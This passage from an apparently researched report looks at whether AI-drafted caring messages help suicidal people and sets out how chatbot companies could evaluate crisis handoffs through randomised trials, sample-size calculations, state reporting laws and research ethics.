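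### Would a caring message written by an AI work as well?

Staff spend most of their time in this design writing and answering texts, which an AI system could do at almost no cost and at any hour of the day or night.

People who think this would work can point to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent research, which reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language. Caring messages are also short and simple, and recipients often forget the wording and the sender. Sydney's texts are the best trial evidence that openly automated messages can help. But people presumably wrote those texts, and the trial did not compare them with texts from a named person.

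Sceptics reply that a caring message matters because it shows that somebody took the trouble to write. The same words no longer show this if software can produce a thousand messages in a second. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies to participants' emotional situations, but the researchers said a human had written some of them. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, as caring messages do. Participants valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped with it.

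Other experiments had similar results. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that 261 participants generally saw writers as less caring and trustworthy once they knew AI was involved, though this depended partly on how visible the human effort remained. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), an AI label made senders seem less warm overall, but not significantly so when they were boasting or blaming someone. The loss of warmth must have come mainly from thanks and apologies, which mean little unless they are sincere.

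*Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* (Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It asked ten people aged 13 to 28 with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour how they would feel about caring messages that AI had drafted and their care team had approved. Most disliked the idea. One had been hurt to learn that a teacher had used AI to write a school recommendation. Another compared hidden AI to "a cutout instead of having a real human being". A few were neutral or positive, and supporters mentioned faster replies. Ten people's answers to a hypothetical question can't show how common these reactions are, but these participants are much closer to the intended recipients than those in most experiments.

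The two positions are compatible because AI can write a message that reads well and people can still value it less once they know AI wrote it. *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people still prefer human empathy even when they rate AI's more highly or have to wait for a human. None of these studies measured self-harm, so I can only guess, but an openly AI-written message would probably do less good than one from a person, and perhaps more than no message.

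Hiding the AI's role would be deceptive, and it might not work for long. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that AI's replies tend to follow a template, and someone who gets eleven of them could notice. A lonely person who discovered that Maya did not exist might feel lonelier than before.

Having software draft the texts would also save at most two minutes per text, a small gain for that risk. Software is more useful for scheduling the texts, sorting replies by urgency and offering a crisis line at night, while a person chooses the words and answers the replies. A company without staff for this could test openly automated texts like those in Sydney, but the texts should not claim that anyone is thinking of the recipient.

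## How to measure whether an AI-triggered handoff helped

Most research on how chatbots respond to suicidal users examines only what the chatbots write. This was true of 20 of the 29 papers that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, and the reviewers call for studies that follow up with users.

### Measures that mislead

The chatbot's referrals are the easiest thing to count, but the count rises when more people use the chatbot, the detector raises more false alarms, or the chatbot repeats itself. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through nearly all of ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped after one. If every repeat counts, a user who refuses ten times adds about eleven referrals to Gemini's total and one to Claude's, even though the user reached nobody in either case.

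Clicks on a helpline link are a more relevant measure, but they don't show whether the user talked to anyone. Satisfaction scores can be misleading because many people turn to AI to avoid burdening anyone, and they may be most satisfied with a chatbot that never suggests talking to another person.

Comparing users who accepted help with users who declined it uses real outcomes, but the two groups can differ in ways that have little to do with risk. In a study by Madelyn Gould's team, described in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, the team interviewed 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care, on average two weeks after the call. Overall, 41.9% had followed through, including 76.7% of those already in treatment and 26.1% of the others. Insured callers were also much more likely to follow through than uninsured ones (59.6% against 35.6%). Depression and suicide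 risk made no detectable difference. Even if a company adjusted perfectly for how suicidal its users were, it could therefore still be comparing insured people who have a therapist with uninsured people who don't.

Comparing the same people before and after a handoff is no better. Landes and colleagues piloted an emergency department programme that sent caring cards to veterans. The 348 veterans who were sent cards averaged 2.5 emergency visits in the six months before and 1.3 in the six months after. But people entered the programme through an emergency visit, so the earlier figure was bound to be high. The pilot recorded too few suicidal acts to analyse.

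### What companies must report by law

American states are about to make referral counts public. By mid-2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All require companies to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and some also require reports.

| Law | What the company reports | Where | Outcomes for users |
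|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals in a year, and its protocols | To the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Number of referrals in a year, and its protocol | On a public website | None |
| Washington HB 2225 | Number of referrals in a year, and its protocols | On its website and in the app | None |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Information about its protocol | To the attorney general | None mentioned in the official summary |

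The details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) and, for Washington, Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's law limits the report to the listed items, so a company can't add outcomes to it, though it can publish them elsewhere.

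An earlier draft of California's law would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The final law instead requires them to report the number of referrals, which doesn't show how many users needed one.

Oregon's referral data could be useful for exposing a company that refers almost nobody, but they can't show whether being referred made anyone safer. The crisis-line operator Lines for Life is more optimistic. It claims in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* that the data will let Oregon "measure the real-world impact of these safeguards".

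California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, which covers children's use of chatbots. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), large companies will need independent audits from 2029, and the auditors must document how the company tested whether its safeguards work. A company could meet this requirement with a trial, but perhaps also by checking that a banner appears when it should. The law does not require anyone to count self-harm. The draft described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the enacted text leaves this out.

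### Randomising between two active handoffs

In the simplest design, software randomly assigns each flagged user to one of two handoffs, such as a signpost or a warm transfer. The company then counts suicide attempts among everyone in each group, including people who ignored the offer. The main assumption is that the groups stay separate, so a user flagged again must get the same handoff as before.

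A trial that compares two handoffs shows only which one is better. When Reger and colleagues randomised who signed the letters sent to veterans, the similar results could have meant that both kinds of letter worked or that neither did. One of the two handoffs should therefore be the least a company could responsibly offer, which is usually a signpost.

Adam's Law creates an opportunity for such a trial. From July 2027, a company that identifies a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. Nobody knows which of the two is safer. A company could apparently randomise between them and comply with the law in both groups.

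A company can ethically assign someone a handoff at random only if it doesn't know which handoff is better for them. If a child has described violence at home, notifying a parent could be dangerous, and the law doesn't require notification where it would risk serious harm. The company would have to exclude such children before randomising.

### Randomising an extra prompt to accept help

A company can also offer everyone the same handoff and randomise how hard it encourages them to accept:

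1. Every flagged user gets the offer of a warm transfer.
2. A random half also get an extra prompt, such as a question about what makes them hesitate.
3. The company compares suicide attempts in the two halves, counting everyone.
4. It divides the difference in attempts by the difference in uptake.

Suppose the prompt raises the share of people who talk to a counsellor from 10% to 25%, and 7.2% of people who saw it attempt suicide within a year, compared with 7.5% of those who didn't. The difference of 0.3 percentage points must come from the extra 15% who talked to a counsellor because of the prompt. Dividing 0.3 by 0.15 gives 2, so talking to a counsellor lowered these people's risk by two percentage points. The study of forced hospital stays in Allegheny County used the same reasoning, with strict and lenient doctors in place of the prompt.

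This works only if the prompt discourages nobody from accepting and affects attempts only by getting more people to accept. A kind prompt might comfort people who still decline, and the calculation would then wrongly attribute that benefit to the counsellor. The result also doesn't measure the effect on people who would accept without a prompt or decline even with one.

Everyone keeps access to help in this design, but the ethical problem is the pressure it can put on people. A prompt strong enough to change many people's minds may be too strong to use on someone in a crisis, especially if the service it leads to might send the police. The trials on Koko and on the Dutch helpline's website tested gentle versions of such prompts, but they measured only whether people clicked a link or said they had made contact.

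### Comparing users just above and just below the alert threshold

Many detectors give each conversation a risk score, and the system acts when the score reaches a cut-off. Someone who scores 0.79 is probably much like someone who scores 0.81, but if the cut-off is 0.80, only the second gets the handoff. Comparing outcomes for people just below and just above the cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

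1. The company records each user's score the first time it comes close to the cut-off.
2. It plots the share of users who later attempt suicide against the score. Without a handoff, this share should rise smoothly.
3. It fits one line to the users below the cut-off and another to the users above it.
4. A sudden drop where the lines meet the cut-off is the effect of the handoff. If the lower line reaches 3.0% and the upper line starts at 2.6%, the handoff reduced the risk by 0.4 percentage points.

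The design assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. If a score of 0.80 also switches the user to a more cautious model, nobody can tell whether the handoff or the new model made the difference. The estimate would also be wrong if users learned which words trigger an alert and avoided them. If staff review the alerts, the comparison has to include people whose alerts they dismissed, because leaving them out would make the groups on either side of the cut-off different. The result applies only to users near the cut-off, and the design typically needs a few times as many of them as a randomised trial would.

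Every alert system needs a cut-off, so the company isn't withholding anything for the sake of research. But it has to find out what happened to people who scored just below the cut-off. They don't know that software scored them, and they haven't agreed to let anyone look up their hospital records. If many of them harmed themselves, the company will also have to explain its choice of cut-off.

### Introducing the handoff region by region in random order

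A company that can't launch a handoff everywhere at once can choose at random which places get it first. It might start in five American states in the first month and add another five each month. In any given month, the states still waiting show what would have happened without the handoff, and anything that affects the whole country affects both groups. The 988 crisis line launched nationwide instead, which is partly why two studies of it could reach opposite conclusions.

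This design assumes that nothing else follows the same random order and that the handoff in one state doesn't affect users in another. A national news story about the first alerts could violate the second assumption. The number of states also limits what the company can learn. People in the same state share crisis centres, hospitals and laws, so a million more users in the same ten states add much less information than a million users in ten new states.

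A regional comparison can include every user, so it can show whether people stop confiding in the chatbot because they know about the handoff. The other designs begin with people who have already written something worrying, so they miss anyone who has decided to keep quiet.

It is still a weak way to detect a change in a state's total suicides. If the users a system flags account for 5% of a state's suicides and the handoff prevents 15% of those deaths, the total falls by 0.75%, which would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. The company therefore needs data on outcomes among its own users.

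People in the last states wait months for something that might help, and no one asks their permission. But if staff can't serve the whole country at first, somebody has to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who. A company could also avoid leaving any region without the handoff. *Cluster randomized adaptive implementation trial comparing a standard versus enhanced implementation intervention* describes a trial in a VA programme that contacts veterans with serious mental illness who have dropped out of care. The trial randomised sites to standard or enhanced support in running the programme, so every site had it.

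### How many people does a trial need?

Researchers usually plan a trial with 80% power and 5% significance. This means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as expected, and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. If p₁ is the risk without the handoff and p₂ the risk with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

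The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Among veterans who had called a crisis line, 7.7% attempted suicide within a year, and an odds ratio of 0.72 would lower this to 5.67%.

1. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.077 × 0.923 = 0.0711 and 0.0567 × 0.9433 = 0.0535, which add up to 0.1246.
2. The difference in risk is 0.0203, and its square is 0.000414.
3. The number needed is 7.85 × 0.1246 ÷ 0.000414, or about 2,400 people in each group.

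That is a manageable trial, but it is large enough only if everyone offered the handoff takes it up. If only a tenth do, and the offer doesn't affect the rest, the difference between the groups shrinks from 2.03 percentage points to 0.2. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so the trial would need roughly a hundred times as many people.

| Share who take up the handoff | Fall in risk across everyone offered it | People needed in each group | Of these, people who reach a human |
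|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.03 points | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 1.02 points | 10,100 | 5,100 |
| 25% | 0.51 points | 42,000 | 10,500 |
| 10% | 0.20 points | 266,000 | 26,600 |

Low uptake also makes a trial more expensive to staff. In the last column, which counts only the group with the handoff, counsellors have to talk to eleven times as many people at 10% uptake as at 100%.

These numbers are optimistic in two ways. The effect may be smaller, and with the more cautious odds ratio of 0.85, a trial needs about 9,000 people per group at full uptake and about 950,000 at 10%. Chatbot users may also be at much lower risk than the veterans. If 1% of them would attempt suicide within a year, a trial needs about 17,000 people per group to detect an odds ratio of 0.72 at full uptake, and about 2 million at 10%.

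An effect on deaths is even harder to detect. If one flagged user in 1,000 died by suicide in a year, a trial would need about 148,000 people per group to detect a 30% fall, even with full uptake. At 10% uptake, it would need about 17 million per group. A single company is unlikely to show an effect on deaths, so it should record deaths in a way that lets researchers combine its trial with others.

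A company should therefore work on uptake before it tests for an effect on self-harm. Raising uptake from 10% to 25% cuts the number of people that test needs by more than four-fifths, and if the handoff works, it also helps two and a half times as many people. Trials of uptake are small and fast, because detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 700 people per group and the company knows within a day who reached a counsellor. The additional people who accept may be the ones in least danger, so the company should check uptake separately among users who have described a plan or an earlier attempt.

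Another way to avoid low uptake is to randomise people who have already accepted a handoff. All of them could talk to a counsellor immediately, since it would be wrong to withhold one from someone who has just asked, and a randomly chosen group could also get a year of follow-up texts. Nearly everyone assigned to the texts would receive them, so the trial would need thousands of people instead of hundreds of thousands.

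### Surveys and records

The cheapest way to learn about outcomes is to ask users. Surveys can pick up suicidal thoughts, and attempts that never led to a hospital visit, but many people don't answer. In the Koko trial, only about 41% answered a few hours after the offer of help, and fewer would probably answer after a year.

Low response is most damaging when it differs between the groups. Suppose 8% of people in both groups attempt suicide, so the handoff has no effect. In the group without the handoff, 40% of people answer the survey whether or not they have attempted suicide, so 8% of the answers report an attempt. In the handoff group, people who have not attempted suicide are grateful and 60% of them answer, but those who have attempted it feel they have let the counsellor down, and only 40% of them answer. Only 5.5% of the answers in that group then report an attempt, so the survey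 would show a fall of almost a third when the true rate had not changed.

Hospital and death records avoid this problem because nobody has to reply. The researchers in the veterans' letters trial counted a suicide attempt if VA staff had filed a report of one or a doctor had recorded a diagnosis code for it, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Are Caring Letters from other Veterans or counselors more effective at preventing suicide attempts* (2020). Death records take longer to arrive, and the researchers expected them about two years after the year of death.

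The VA already knew who its patients were, but a chatbot company would need at least a name and date of birth to find someone in hospital or death records. The company would then hold a file connecting identifiable people to their suicidal thoughts, which a hacker could steal or a court could order it to hand over. People might also confide less in a chatbot that asks for their legal name.

An independent research body could reduce the danger. The company would send it each person's identity and trial group but none of the conversation. The research body would look up the outcomes, send back only totals for each group and then delete the names. It would still know that everyone on the list had been flagged, so users should have to agree first.

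If the company asks for this agreement before it randomises, the two groups remain comparable, though the result applies only to people willing to give their names. Asking first also slows recruitment. If one flagged user in five agrees, a trial that needs two groups of 266,000 has to ask nearly 2.7 million people. OpenAI's estimate implies that more than 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but many are probably the same people from week to week.

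### When contact brings more harm to light

A handoff that leads people to seek care can increase the amount of harm recorded even if it prevents harm. This is detection bias, a difference between groups in the share of harm that gets recorded.

Suppose 10% of people attempt suicide without the handoff and 8% with it. Suppose also that records capture 50% of the attempts in the first group but 65% in the second, because more people in the second group are in touch with services.

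| | Without handoff | With handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted suicide | 10% | 8% |
| Share of attempts on record | 50% | 65% |
| Recorded attempts | 5.0% | 5.2% |

The handoff prevented a fifth of all attempts, but it seems from the records to have caused a few, because a larger share of attempts was detected. Better detection may have hidden a benefit in the same way in the evaluation of the veterans' letters and in the World Health Organization trial.

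Researchers can reduce detection bias by asking everyone the same questions at the same times, using interviewers who don't know who got the handoff. Counting severe cases separately also helps, because this bias affects them less. If mild cases rise in the handoff group while severe ones fall, better detection is a likely explanation. If both rise, the company should seriously consider that the handoff may do harm.

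### Harms to record

A company that measures only benefits will miss the harm to people whom a handoff frightens or embarrasses. The most serious harm is probably unwanted police contact. The chatbot company can't see when this happens, so its agreement with the crisis line should require the line to report the number of emergency dispatches among transferred users, with and without the person's consent.

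Lost trust is harder to measure. In a short survey, the company could ask users whether they would tell the chatbot again if they felt suicidal, and whether the handoff had made anything worse at home. It can also compare how many people in each group have stopped using the chatbot a month later. Some will have left because they feel better or have found a therapist, so the number is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

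Fewer worrying messages after a handoff could mean that people have recovered or that they have learned to hide what they think. To tell these apart, researchers can ask a sample of users about suicidal thoughts in a confidential survey whose answers the company never sees. If users in the handoff group report as many suicidal thoughts as users in the group without handoffs, but the chatbot detects fewer, they are probably hiding them from the chatbot.

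### Can withholding a handoff be ethical?

Many people will feel that it is wrong for a company to know that someone is suicidal and choose its response at random. For a helpline number, they are right in practice, because the state laws on companion chatbots already require a referral, so a trial that withheld one would be illegal. They are also right about an emergency response to someone who has already taken an overdose.

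Chatbots usually just name a service, so a trial that offered half the flagged users a direct connection to a human would give more help than they get now. The trial might also protect people from unexpected harm, since self-harm rose among outpatients offered online skills training, a programme that looked harmless. Giving everyone an untested handoff would also expose them to unknown risks, and without a comparison group nobody could tell whether it helped or harmed them.

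Researchers in the earlier Newcastle, Sydney and outreach trials randomised people first and never asked the comparison group for consent. The argument for this is that asking someone to join a suicide prevention trial is itself a contact, and that those who agree are unlike the people a programme would reach in practice. The drawback is that some people never learn that they took part in research.

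The VA enrolled veterans in its letters programme automatically and let them opt out. It also withheld letters from some people who were probably at higher risk. Veterans who had finished the year of letters and then contacted the crisis line again were randomly assigned to receive three more letters or none. This trial includes the randomised no-letter comparison that the main evaluation lacked, but its registry entry lists no results.

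The VA classed the whole project as an internal evaluation, so it needed no ethics review as research. According to the ISRCTN record, the justification was that the project was not designed to inform anything outside the VA, and the acting director of the VA's suicide prevention programme confirmed the decision. That office also helped pay for the evaluation, and the results have since informed people well outside the VA. A later pilot, *Successful pilot implementation of mailing lethal means safety devices to veterans calling the Veterans Crisis Line*, had a better safeguard, because a local ethics board also reviewed the project and agreed that it was not research.

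Chatbot companies could easily describe a trial as routine product testing in the same way, but they would have less justification than the VA. The veterans had called a crisis line run by their own health system, while a chatbot user may have come for help with homework. An outside ethics board should approve the trial, and an independent committee should be able to stop it. That committee needs data on everyone randomised, including people who decline help.

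For follow-up texts, the company can ask users for consent at sign-up. It could explain that it doesn't know whether the texts help, that a lottery will decide who gets them, and that everyone can reach a crisis line at any time.

### The least a company could publish

A company could publish the following figures once a year for each kind of handoff, leaving out any count small enough to identify someone.

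| Figure | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Users, users flagged and users offered the handoff | Counts people, so that repeated messages don't inflate the total |
| Users who reached a human, and their typical wait | Shows uptake and whether anybody answered |
| Share of flagged users whom clinicians judge to be at risk, from a random sample | Shows how many alarms are false |
| Users at risk whom the system missed, from a sample of conversations just below the cut-off | Shows whether the company has reduced false alarms by missing people |
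| Alerts to relatives, and emergency dispatches with and without consent | Shows how often the handoff became intrusive |
| Users who left within a month, with and without the handoff | Gives early warning of lost trust |
| Suicide attempts, hospital admissions and deaths in each randomised group, and how many people nobody could trace | Shows whether the handoff reduced harm |

Companies already hold most of the data for the first four rows. The fifth requires cooperation from crisis lines, and the last two require a comparison group. A company that hasn't run a trial should say it doesn't know whether its handoff reduces harm.
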